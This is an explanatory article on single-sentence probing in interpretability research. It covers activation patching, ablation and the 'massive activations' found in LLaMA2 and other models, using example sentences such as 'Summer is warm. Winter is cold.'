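# Single-sentence probing in interpretability research

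## What it means to study a language model through one sentence

Single-sentence probing is a way of studying how a language model works internally by running it on one chosen sentence. A researcher runs the model on the sentence once and records the numbers it computes between input and output. Often the researcher then changes some of those numbers, runs the model again and compares the two outputs. The practice belongs to interpretability research, the part of machine learning that tries to explain what a neural network does by examining its insides, and in particular to mechanistic interpretability, which looks for the internal steps behind a given behaviour.

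Studying a model through one sentence is appealing because it takes very little compute, one figure can show the numbers the model computes for the sentence at a given layer, and anyone with the same model can repeat the experiment. Many readers know certain findings mainly through one line of text. For instance, they associate "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." with massive activations, a handful of internal numbers thousands of times larger than the typical one. People usually use the sentence to draw conclusions about the model, which accepts any text, and sometimes about language models in general. Whether one sentence can support such a conclusion depends on what the researcher measured and what the conclusion claims.

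### From a sentence to a prediction

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the example prompt "The Colosseum is in". A language model that has learned the relevant fact continues it with "Rome".

The model operates on tokens rather than words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into these tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary of common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. We will treat each of the four words here as one token, though a real tokenizer may well split "Colosseum". Many models also expect a special token at the start of every input, called the BOS ("beginning of sequence") token. Like full stops, commas and line breaks, it marks the form of a text more than its content, so we will call all of these "structural tokens". They go through the same computation as "Colosseum" does.

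A lookup table turns each token into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, depending on the model. The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, each of which produces a new list of the same length for every token. This list is the token's hidden state at that layer, and each number in it is an activation. (Some papers use "hidden state" for the lists of all the tokens together.) *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports about 40,000 activations at a single layer when LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, processes a short sentence. The model has 32 layers, so one short sentence produces more than a million activations. They all depend on the sentence, unlike the model's weights, which were fixed during training.

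A layer does not overwrite the hidden state. It adds to it. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward block, and for any one token the update is

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + A(ℓ) + F(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the hidden state after layer ℓ, A(ℓ) is what the attention block contributes and F(ℓ) is what the feed-forward block contributes. Follow this back to the start and the final hidden state is the embedding plus every contribution along the way. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) calls it a "running sum". The usual name is the residual stream, and later papers credit this way of looking at the model to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The addition matters for anyone who wants to take a model apart. Whatever layer 3 adds is still a term in the sum that layer 20 receives, so components far apart in the stack can affect each other directly,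 as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out. (A later component can also add something that cancels an earlier term.) And a researcher can ask of any component, at any token, what it put in.

The two blocks differ in what they take as input. A feed-forward block handles each position alone: its contribution at "Colosseum" depends only on the current hidden state of "Colosseum". Attention is the part that moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel. At position i, a head computes a score for each position j, based on how well a list derived from token i (the query) matches a list derived from token j (the key). A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The head then transforms the hidden states with a learned matrix, averages them using those weights, and adds the result to the hidden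 state at position i. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, with the indices written out, the output is

Σ a(i, j) · x(j) · W, summed over all j ≤ i

where a(i, j) is the weight, x(j) is the hidden state at position j and W is the learned matrix.

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask. It means that a token's hidden states can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In "The Colosseum is in", the hidden states of "is" can carry information about the Colosseum, but those of "The" cannot. Replacing "in" with "near" leaves the hidden states at the first three positions unchanged in every layer. Only the last token's hidden states can depend on the whole prompt.

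That last position also produces the prediction. The model rescales the final hidden state of "in" and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and "Rome" should rank near the top. Since the final hidden state is a sum, a researcher can also split the logit of "Rome" into the shares that individual heads and feed-forward blocks contributed, provided the rescaling factor stays fixed. Ferrando and colleagues' primer calls this direct logit attribution. "Direct" means that the calculation leaves out any influence a head has by changing what later layers compute.

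### Changing a value and running again

Recorded activations show what was present during a run, but not what the output depended on. To find that out, researchers intervene by changing a value partway through the run, letting the later layers compute as usual from the altered value, and looking at the new output.

Ablation is an intervention that removes a value. In the simplest version, the researcher sets a component's activations to zero and checks whether the probability of "Rome" drops. But zero has no special meaning inside a network, so many researchers instead replace the activations with their average over a set of other texts, which they call mean ablation.

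What ablation cannot easily tell is why the component mattered. As Heimersheim and Nanda explain, the activations on the Colosseum prompt hold many pieces of information at once: that the text is English, that the landmark is the Colosseum, that the sentence states a fact about a location. Remove a component that deals with any of these and the output may suffer. Patching is more selective. It replaces a value with the corresponding value from another run, and this is why it needs a second prompt, one that differs from the first in just the respect under study. The procedure goes like this:

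1. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save the activations.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one chosen activation or group of activations, say the output of one feed-forward block at the landmark's position, with the saved values.
3. See how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
4. Repeat for the other blocks and positions.

The contrasting prompt determines which components patching can identify. Patching in activations from an Italian version of the sentence identifies components that deal with the language. Comparing "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "The Colosseum is in the country of" identifies whatever determines which fact about the landmark the model produces. Patching does not reveal components that do the same thing in both runs, such as one that promotes place names after "is in" when the contrasting prompt is about the Louvre.

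The two prompts in a pair must have the same number of tokens, or their positions don't correspond. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) leaves out pairs whose lengths differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes that every component under test also needs its own run. Studying one sentence can therefore still take a fair amount of computation. For a 32-layer model and a four-token prompt, patching each feed-forward block at each position takes 128 runs.

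The direction of the patch also matters. Copying values from the Louvre run (the corrupted run) into the Colosseum run (the clean run) tests whether the original values were necessary for "Rome". Copying in the other direction tests whether the Colosseum values are sufficient to bring "Rome" back. The two tests can give different results for the same component. If the model outputs "Rome" only when components A and B both carry the right signal, corrupting either one breaks the answer, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back, because the other is still corrupted. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings "Rome" back, and corrupting one does no visible harm.

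To put a number on the effect of restoring a value, *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses the score

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term measures performance in the run of that name. Suppose the measure is the logit of "Rome" minus the logit of "Paris", and that it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 after patching. The score is then 6/8, or 0.75: the patch recovered three quarters of the gap.

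### The other meaning of "probing"

In much of the literature, probing instead means training a classifier on activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes how a researcher runs a trained model on many labelled texts, then trains a second, usually small, model to predict the labels from the hidden states. For example, a researcher could label sentences about landmarks by whether the landmark is in Europe, train the classifier on some of them, and test it on the rest. High accuracy would show that the hidden states carry information about the continent, but not that the language model uses it. Some of the accuracy may also reflect what the classifier itself learned.

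Single-sentence probing uses no classifier or labelled dataset. Researchers therefore don't need to worry about what a classifier learned, but they also lack the many examples that classifier probing requires.

### What a conclusion can assert

Suppose a researcher has patched the Colosseum prompt and found a feed-forward block that seems to supply "Rome". The researcher could make quite different claims about this finding in the paper. The examples below are invented.

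| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The mechanism occurs on at least one input | On "The Colosseum is in", a feed-forward block raises the logit of "Rome". |
| Invariance | The mechanism or value is the same on every input of a stated kind | The block raises the logit of the right city for every landmark. |
| Prevalence | The mechanism operates on a stated share of inputs | The block does this for 80% of sentences about landmarks. |
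| Location | A particular component or position does the work | The work happens in layer 15, at the landmark's last token. |
| Transfer | The finding holds in other models | Larger models of the same family have such a block too. |

Claims often combine these, and everyday phrasing tends to make it unclear which ones are meant. For example, "The model retrieves the city in its middle layers" is clearly about location, but it doesn't specify whether this happens on this prompt, on most prompts or on all of them.

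Comparing a component's location across models requires choosing how to define location. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, distinguishes absolute position ("always layer 3") from relative position ("middle layers"). Heads within a layer are numbered arbitrarily in the standard architecture, so there is no intrinsic reason for head 1 of layer 3 to do the same job in two models, even if they share a design and training data. A claim that a finding transfers between models must therefore state what carries over. It might be only that some component performs the function, or also where that component sits, when in training it appears, or which other components it works with. Trott describes the problem in terms of samples and populations, since researchers examine particular models and want to draw conclusions about language models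 in general. In those terms, a study of one sentence in one model has a sample size of one for both sentences and models.

Claims also differ in the evidence behind them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, borrow a three-step ladder from the study of causation. The bottom step, association, is about whether an activation goes along with a behaviour. The next, intervention, is about whether changing the activation changes the behaviour over the prompts tested. The top step, the counterfactual, is about whether a different activation would have led to a different output for one particular input. A counterfactual claim is in one respect the strongest, but it covers only one pass through the network. To extend it to other inputs, Joshi and colleagues require a structural model, which is an account of how the variables determine one another.

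### Four kinds of input

An ordinary sentence, such as the Colosseum prompt, is one that a researcher wrote or picked because it is short and clear, not because it is representative.

A template turns a single sentence into a set of prompts. "The [landmark] is in" gives one prompt for each landmark on a list, and the researcher can average the results across them. But even a thousand such prompts differ only in the landmark. They are all in English and have the same form, with the landmark right after "The".

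A corpus sample comes from text that people wrote for reasons other than testing a model. Sun and colleagues supplement their short sentences with 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens each from RedPajama, a large open text collection, and Trott uses the Natural Stories Corpus, which has ten English stories of about a thousand words each. Such samples contain headings, lists, quotations and odd punctuation that templates leave out, but they are limited to what the collection includes. The ten stories, for example, contain no computer code.

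Finally, a researcher can construct an input to make something fail, often the model itself. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, mentions adversarial inputs, which get past a model's safety training by exploiting its tendency to follow instructions. A researcher can also test an explanation this way. Suppose the explanation is that a certain block supplies the city from the landmark's name alone. If that is right, the block should still promote "Rome" when the prompt is "In this novel the Colosseum stands in Paris. In the novel, the Colosseum is in", and the researcher can check whether it does.

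## The sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and massive activations

Sun and colleagues ran LLaMA2-7B on short, ordinary sentences such as "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." and plotted the magnitude (absolute value) of every activation in the hidden states of all the tokens at a middle layer. Almost all the activations are tiny compared with the largest few. Up to four stand out, and the largest is about 10,000 times the median.

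Here are the largest magnitudes they list for one layer of LLaMA2-7B, the larger LLaMA2-13B and Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral AI:

| Model | Largest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622 | 1,547 | 802 | 477 | 157 | 0.2 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264 | 781 | 51 | 51 | 47 | 0.4 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | 5,296 | 1,015 | 468 | 303 | 0.3 |

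Sun and colleagues don't name the text that produced these values, so they may not come from the summer sentence itself.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" calls an activation massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least or around 1,000 times the median magnitude at that layer. The paper describes this definition as loose, and it leaves unclear whether the fifth-largest activation in LLaMA2-7B qualifies. That activation is above 100 and nearly 800 times the median, but the paper counts only four massive activations in this model. The borderline case matters little, because the fourth-largest activation is three times the fifth. LLaMA2-13B has no borderline case, because the next magnitude below 781 is 51.

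Each token's hidden state in LLaMA2-7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and researchers call each position in that list a feature dimension. The massive activations always appear in dimensions 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token of the text and the first full stop or line break. In "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." those two tokens are "Summer" and the full stop after "warm", so the sentence pair has four massive activations.

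In LLaMA2-7B these values appear abruptly in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. A large number that an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it. (*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, from 2026, traces the large numbers to a few early feed-forward blocks.)

Massive activations are easy to confuse with outlier features, which earlier work on model compression described. An outlier feature is a dimension whose values are fairly large at many tokens, while a massive activation is a single number at a single token. Sun and colleagues looked for both in the same models. They counted a dimension as an outlier feature if its magnitude exceeded 6 in more than a quarter of the layers and at more than 6% of the tokens, on more than 90 of 100 sequences. They found 10 such dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none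 of them contained the massive activations.

### Splitting the attention output

Sun and colleagues also wanted to know what these massive activations do, and they explicitly used the sentence "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." to investigate.

"Massive Activations in Large Language Models" reports that from layer 3 onwards, just after the massive activations appear, LLaMA2-7B's attention goes mostly to the two tokens that carry them. The paper shows this on a prompt from MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Before the softmax, the scores between ordinary tokens are mostly negative, while scores for the tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. The softmax exponentiates the scores, so a modest gap between them becomes a large difference in attention. If two tokens had scores of 1 and −5, the first would get e⁶, or about 400, times as much weight as the second.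 Researchers call a token that draws a large share of attention regardless of its meaning an attention sink.

The next step was to separate what the sinks contribute to the output of attention from what all the other tokens contribute. Let C be the set of sink tokens. For the token at position i,

output(i) = Σ a(i, j) · v(j), over j in C, + Σ a(i, j) · v(j), over j not in C

with j ≤ i in both sums and a(i, j) as the attention weight, as before. The value vector v(j) is a list that the head computes from the hidden state at position j.

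The summer sentence has eight tokens, counting the full stops, and C consists of "Summer" at position 1 and the first full stop at position 4. For "cold", at position 7, the first sum is a(7, 1) · v(1) + a(7, 4) · v(4), and the second sum covers positions 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7.

A sum can be split this way for any choice of C, but Sun and colleagues found that in LLaMA2-7B the first sum is nearly identical from token to token, so it behaves like a bias. In a linear layer, y = Wx + b, the term Wx depends on the input x, but the bias b does not. If the first sum is the same list of numbers at "Winter", "is" and "cold", it can't be used to tell these tokens apart, and anything specific to a token has to come from the second sum. Because the attention weights add up to one, giving more weight to C also leaves less for the other tokens.

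The first sum is the same at every token because the massive activations make the value vectors v(1) and v(4) alike. These vectors do not depend on i, so only the weights can vary. If the vectors differed, a head that gave most of its weight to "Summer" at one position and to the full stop at another would produce a different sum at each.

Before a head uses a hidden state, the model normalizes it. LLaMA2 divides every number in the token's list by the list's root mean square (the square root of the average of the squares), then multiplies each by a learned factor. Take the four largest values in the table and assume that 2,622 and 1,547 belong to the first token, 802 and 477 to the full stop, and that the signs match. The root mean square for the first token is then about

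√((2622² + 1547²) / 4096) ≈ 47.6

since the other 4,094 numbers hardly matter. Dividing by 47.6 turns the two massive values into about 55 and 33, and a typical value of 0.2 into 0.004. For the full stop, the root mean square is about 14.6, and dividing by that also gives about 55 and 33. The full stop's massive activations started out less than a third as large as those of the first token, but after normalization the two lists are almost the same. This fits what Sun and colleagues observed in the model, where the normalized lists at such tokens are close to zero except in two places and look extremely similar.

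If both value vectors are roughly equal to some list v, the first sum is roughly (a(i, 1) + a(i, 4)) · v, and only the total weight on the two sinks matters. For example, if a head gives the sinks weights of 0.6 and 0.3 at "Winter" and 0.5 and 0.4 at "cold", the first sum is roughly 0.9 · v at both tokens.

The causal mask complicates this slightly at the start of the sentence. "Summer" can attend only to itself, and "is" and "warm" come before the full stop, so the first three tokens can attend to only one member of C. When Sun and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more short prompts, among them "Will it snow?" followed by a line break and "Check the forecast.", they compared only the tokens after both sinks. In each of the layers they examined (3, 15 and 30), the first sum was strikingly similar across all four prompts. Normalization would explain this too, because if the value vector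 at a sink depends almost entirely on two numbers that hardly change from text to text, the vector will hardly change either.

Sun and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2 model in which every head had one extra learned key vector and one extra learned value vector, attached to no token. These vectors gave the model an explicit place to store an attention bias. The model performed as well as a standard GPT-2 but developed no massive activations, and most of its attention went to the extra vectors. When the extra vectors were fixed at zero instead of learned, massive activations still appeared.

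Later work suggests that the link between massive activations and attention is less simple. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter LLaMA model with a different function in place of the normalization layers. The massive activations went away, but attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* also questions whether massive activations are the main cause of the concentration, and argues that massive activations and attention sinks together keep attention from mixing the tokens too much. These results don't contradict the split on the summer sentence, but they make it harder to read the split as proof that attention sinks need massive activations.

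### Which findings rest on short sentences

Sun and colleagues based only part of their account on the sentence about summer and winter. The short sentences show that massive activations exist and what they look like. The evidence for the attention split comes from the summer sentence and the four additional prompts, all run on LLaMA2-7B, and the attention patterns come from a handful of individual prompts in several models.

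*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* switches from short sentences to 100 RedPajama sequences, about 410,000 tokens in total, to study where these activations occur. It averages the layer-by-layer magnitudes over these sequences. The longer texts also confirmed the locations of LLaMA2-7B's massive activations.

Testing the claim that the values are constant requires many texts, because a single run gives only one value for each activation. Over the 100 sequences, the largest activation in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,556.8 with a standard deviation of 141.0, and the second largest averaged −1,507.0 with a standard deviation of 83.0, a spread of about 5.5% in both cases. In LLaMA2-13B the spread was only about 1%. A comparison activation, picked from the top 1% by magnitude in LLaMA2-7B, averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, several times the size of its mean. "Constant" is therefore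 a fair summary only in the sense of "within a few per cent".

Sun and colleagues also changed the massive activations once, in the layer where they first appear (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B). They then measured perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text, on three text collections, and accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks without worked examples in the prompt.

| LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Mean accuracy on five benchmarks |
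|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% |
| Massive activations set to zero | infinite | 36.75% |
| Massive activations set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% |

Three of the five benchmarks offer two answers and the other two mostly offer four, so guessing would score around 40%. Setting four numbers to zero therefore leaves the model no better than chance. LLaMA2-13B, which has only two massive activations, falls from 71.94% to 37.50% when they are set to zero, but scores 71.92% when they are set to the mean.

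Zeroing the massive activations shows that the model can't work without large values in these places. Setting them to their mean shows that it doesn't need the small variations around the average, so those variations can't carry much information about the text. This is what one would expect of a bias, a value that the model needs but that can be the same for every text.

As a control, Sun and colleagues zeroed the same number of activations of about median size, and performance did not drop. This rules out the possibility that zeroing any four activations would severely harm performance. But zeroing a typical activation changes it by only about 0.2, while zeroing the largest changes it by about 2,600, so the control does not test the effect of an equally large change elsewhere. Setting the massive activations to their mean values is a more informative comparison because it keeps them close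 to their normal size.

Owen and colleagues, citing the original code, write that the set-to-mean step considered only token positions taken from one particular sentence, and they give the summer sentence as the example. This could matter because the first full stop is the fourth token in this sentence but might be the thirtieth in an encyclopedia article, where a procedure that always replaced the activations at position 4 would miss it. Owen and colleagues therefore located the massive activations in 100 RedPajama samples, averaged them separately for first tokens and later tokens, and substituted these averages wherever massive activations occurred in the test texts. For LLaMA2-7B with a BOS token in front, the perplexity on WikiText was 5.13 both before and after the change, compared with 8,977 when the activations were set to zero. So the conclusion about this model does not depend on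 the positions in one sentence.

### Why an ordinary sentence was enough to find them

Sun and colleagues give no reason, in the paper or on the project page, for choosing "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." The reasons below, which are not theirs, concern why such a plain sentence could work at all without any input designed to break the explanation.

One run is enough to show that a massive activation exists, partly because the effect is so large. Random variation between sentences could not plausibly produce an activation 10,000 times the median. If a head instead raised the logit of the right answer by a tenth of its usual variation, a researcher would need many prompts to tell the effect from chance.

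Sun and colleagues suggest that models store the bias at the first token because every text has one, and it is the only token that all positions can attend to. If that is right, nearly any text should trigger the effect, so there is no need to search for a special one.

For the first token, the causal mask makes the argument exact. Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token in most of their experiments, so the hidden states of "Summer" depend on "Summer" alone and are the same in every text that starts with this token. One run is therefore enough to show whether the token has massive activations in all of these texts. To check whether LLaMA2-7B has massive activations at the first token of every text, a researcher could test each token in its large but finite vocabulary. Likewise, the first full stop has the same hidden states in every text that begins "Summer is warm."

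Like "Summer", "Winter" names a season, has a capital letter and opens a sentence, but it doesn't open the text and doesn't carry massive activations. So in LLaMA2-7B, neither starting a sentence nor having a capital letter is enough to give a token massive activations.

The two full stops are an even closer match, because they are the same token and start from the same embedding, but only the first carries massive activations. The embedding lookup table can't explain this difference, so the model must compute something at the first full stop that depends on what came before it. The effect is also unlikely to simply fade with distance from the start, because "warm", the token just before the first full stop, has no massive activations.

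"Is" occurs twice and has no massive activations either time. It is a common word with little meaning of its own, and it first appears right after "Summer". So in LLaMA2-7B, a frequent, uninformative word doesn't necessarily have massive activations, even near the beginning of a text.

Two tokens in one sentence always differ in more than one way, so these comparisons would be weak evidence if the differences in values were small. Here, one token in a pair has values in the hundreds or thousands, and the other has nothing comparable. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the sentence as its running example. It traces all eight positions in a different family of models, and the same two tokens stand out.

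It is impossible to tell from this sentence alone whether massive activations depend on a token's position or its identity. "Summer" is the first token and the first full stop is the fourth, so a model that always placed massive activations at positions 1 and 4 would produce the same pattern.

### What happens if the sentence changes

The obvious remedy is to edit the sentence. Sun and colleagues sort the models they studied into three groups by where the massive activations occur, and the grouping implies a result for each edit:

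- In LLaMA2-13B, MPT and GPT-2, only the starting token carries them.
- In LLaMA2-7B and its chat version, the starting token and the first "strong" delimiter do. A strong delimiter is a full stop or a line break.
- In LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, they occur at the starting token, at delimiters including commas, and at certain words with little meaning, such as "and", "from" and "of".

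The table gives predictions, not measurements, for seven versions of the sentence, based on these descriptions. "Perhaps" marks entries that are uncertain because the description of the group doesn't state that every delimiter carries massive activations.

| Text | LLaMA2-13B, MPT, GPT-2 | LLaMA2-7B | Mixtral-8x7B and similar models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer is warm. Winter is cold. | "Summer" | "Summer", first full stop | "Summer", first full stop, perhaps the second |
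| Water is warm. Winter is cold. | "Water" | "Water", first full stop | "Water", first full stop, perhaps the second |
| Summer is warm Winter is cold. | "Summer" | "Summer", final full stop | "Summer", perhaps the full stop |
| Summer is warm Winter is cold | "Summer" | "Summer" | "Summer" |
| Summer is warm, winter is cold. | "Summer" | "Summer", final full stop | "Summer", comma, perhaps the full stop |
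| Summer is warm (line break) Winter is cold. | "Summer" | "Summer", line break | "Summer", line break, perhaps the full stop |
| Summer is warm and winter is cold. | "Summer" | "Summer", final full stop | "Summer", "and", perhaps the full stop |

Deleting the first full stop is the most useful edit for LLaMA2-7B. The final full stop, which carries no massive activations in the original, then becomes the first in the text and should acquire them. If they depended on position 4 instead, they would appear at "Winter". Deleting both full stops should leave two massive activations, both at "Summer". This last case has direct support, since Sun and colleagues report exactly two in LLaMA2-7B when a text has neither a full stop nor a line break.

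Changing the first word tests whether "Summer" is special, which it almost certainly isn't, since the 100 long sequences came from a general text collection. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports a more direct test with the same sentence in OLMo, another open model. After the tokens were shuffled into nonsense, the first token was still an attention sink in many heads of layer 24, even when it was an uncapitalized word that rarely begins a sentence. The first full stop still shared the attention. The experiment measured attention, not massive activations, so it tests the prediction only indirectly. The paper also concludes that a token's meaning matters more than its position, which is hard to reconcile with a sink that stays on the first token whatever the word is.

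Sun and colleagues tried one edit, putting a BOS token in front of their short inputs. They report that the massive activations kept their locations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but that some moved to the BOS token in Mixtral-8x7B.

On "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", LLaMA2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B may well look alike, with massive activations at the first word and at a full stop. A researcher who tested only this sentence could put them in the same group. A comma or an "and" in the middle would be the most informative addition, because either one should carry massive activations in Mixtral-8x7B but not in LLaMA2-7B.

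The tokens missing from the original sentence also limit how the rule can be worded. In LLaMA2-7B, a line break can take the place of the first full stop as the second location, but the sentence has no line break, so from it alone one would describe the location as "the first full stop". Mixtral-8x7B's massive activations also occur at "and" and "of", although the sentence alone might suggest that they occur only at structural tokens.

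Even the longer list of tokens doesn't fully determine where massive activations will appear. In LLaMA2-70B, Sun and colleagues found them at some numerals, such as "0" and "2", but not others. Owen and colleagues later found them in some other models at words such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", which are neither delimiters nor words with little meaning.

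## Why the result holds for other texts but not for every model

Because of the causal mask, the massive activations at "Summer" in LLaMA2-7B are the same in every text that begins with this token. Whether the result holds depends very little on the first word, for reasons a 2026 paper explains in detail, but a great deal on the model.

### Trying every possible first token

In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Shangwen Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) put each token of the vocabulary at the first position and counted how many acquired massive activations. (Mingjie Sun, who led the 2024 paper on massive activations, is a different researcher.) In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens (99.65%) did. The share was at least 98.4% in all seven models they tested, which came from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. Most of the exceptions are rare characters from scripts with little training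 text, and their embeddings are still close to their initial values.

These 32,000 cases cover every text that anyone could give LLaMA2-7B without a BOS token. Invariance claims normally rest on a sample of inputs that is assumed to be representative, but here the researchers could check every case, and they found 113 exceptions. The count only measures whether massive activations occur, not whether they are equally large after every first word. The best evidence about their size is still the spread of about 5.5% over 100 long texts.

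The same tokens rarely carry massive activations at later positions, so position matters far more than the word. Results from image models give this explanation some indirect support. Sun and colleagues also examined Vision Transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and found massive activations in fixed dimensions but at different patches in different images. Each patch can attend to all the others, so no patch has the special status of a first token.

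### How one block produces a number in the thousands

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trace the massive activations to a single feed-forward block, in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B. Near the end of the network, one or a few other blocks cancel these activations by adding almost the same numbers with the opposite sign.

In these models, a feed-forward block multiplies the normalized hidden state h by two matrices, which gives two long lists of numbers. It passes the first list through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and uses a third matrix to combine the products into its output. SiLU turns large negative numbers into almost zero but hardly changes large positive ones. At tokens that acquire massive activations, it leaves the first list nearly as it was, so each product is roughly

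(g · h) × (u · h)

where g is a row of the first matrix and u is the matching row of the second. The dot stands for the dot product: multiply two lists number by number and add up the results. For a few of these products, g and u point in almost the same direction. The two factors are then nearly proportional to each other, and their product behaves like a square. The third matrix also gives these products unusually large weights.

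What the block adds to a massive dimension k is therefore close to

λ(k) · (s · h)²

The symbols have the following meanings:

- h is the token's normalized hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers in LLaMA2-7B.
- s is a fixed direction, also a list of 4,096 numbers, scaled so that their squares add up to one.
- λ(k) is the gain of dimension k, a fixed number that is exceptionally large (in either direction from zero) for the massive dimensions.

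The model's weights determine s and λ(k), so neither depends on the text. The massive dimensions have nearly the same s but different gains.

Normalization scales h so that its squares add up to 4,096. The dot product s · h is then 64 · cos θ, where θ is the angle between s and h, and the block's output becomes 4,096 · λ(k) · cos² θ. (The paper's next line has √4096 and an unsquared cosine instead, which doesn't follow from the formula and looks like a slip.)

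Suppose the gain is 1 in one dimension and −0.59 in another. These gains and the cosines in the table are invented, but they lead to outputs much like the real ones.

| Token | cos θ | s · h | (s · h)² | Output with gain 1 | Output with gain −0.59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary word | 0.016 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.6 |
| First full stop | 0.44 | 28.2 | 793 | 793 | −468 |
| First token | 0.80 | 51.2 | 2,621 | 2,621 | −1,547 |

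A cosine of 0.016 is about what is expected for two unrelated directions in 4,096 dimensions. The first token aligns with s about 50 times as well as the ordinary word does, but its output is 2,600 times as large because the block's output grows with the square of the alignment. A moderate alignment with one direction can therefore produce an activation far larger than all the others.

The formula also explains why massive activations come in sets. The high-gain dimensions all respond together, and only when a token aligns with s. The ratio between two dimensions depends only on their gains. In LLaMA2-7B, the measured ratio is 1,547/2,622, or 0.59, for the two largest values and 477/802, or 0.60, for the next two. The formula predicts these nearly equal ratios if the first pair belongs to the first token and the second pair to the full stop.

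*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to one layer in each model, and attributes them to the parameters of both the normalization and the feed-forward block. The amplifier explains how LLaMA2-7B gets its massive activations, but a model can also develop them without the squaring. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the design at a time. The largest activation reached 3,818 with the usual feed-forward block, 688 with a single linear layer in its place, and 637 with attention blocks only. In the last two designs, the large values build up over several layers instead of appearing in one step.

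### How first tokens and full stops reach the amplifier

A first token aligns with s because it can attend only to itself. Every attention head gives it a weight of 1, however well the query matches the key, so the attention block reduces to multiplying the normalized hidden state by one fixed matrix. This matrix is the same for every text, so training can shape it to turn nearly any embedding towards s. At later positions, the heads mix several tokens in proportions that depend on the text, and the result rarely points towards s.

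According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, full stops and line breaks behave almost as if they were the only token in the text. Their embeddings point in nearly the same direction as the learned factors that the model applies during normalization, so normalization leaves them unusually large. As a result, heads in the early layers give most of a full stop's attention to the full stop itself, whatever comes before it. The same fixed transformations then turn the full stop towards s as well.

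This account doesn't explain why the second full stop in "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." has no massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. It has the same embedding as the first, so by this reasoning it should attend to itself too. One possibility, which the paper does not raise, is that the second full stop divides its attention between itself and the first, whose key is presumably just as large, and so loses the isolation that massive activations require. A researcher could easily check this by comparing how much attention each full stop in the example gives itself in the first two layers. This explanation couldn't hold for every model, however, because in some models later delimiters have massive activations too.

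After the amplifying block, normalization leaves these tokens with nearly identical vectors, which have two moderately large values and values near zero elsewhere. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that the hidden states of such tokens in LLaMA2-7B pointed in different directions before the block and in almost the same direction after it.

A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized list by a matrix. If only two numbers in the list matter, the key combines just two rows of that matrix in nearly fixed proportions, so it hardly varies from text to text. In some heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to this key than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and the token that carries it becomes an attention sink. In other heads, the queries lie closer to the ordinary keys, and attention depends on the content of the text. The summer sentence works as well as almost any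 other because this mechanism doesn't depend on seasons or temperatures. The result can differ between models because it depends on how a model normalizes its hidden states and on its trained weights.

### Setting the values to zero in other models

Setting four activations to zero destroyed LLaMA2-7B's performance, and setting two to zero did the same to LLaMA2-13B. Owen and colleagues repeated the test on 18 models, again changing the massive activations only in the layer where they first appear. The table gives the WikiText perplexity for ten of these models, with a BOS token in front of the text. The Gemma models are from Google, and Phi-4 is from Microsoft.

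| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| GPT-2 | 30.42 | 30.57 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
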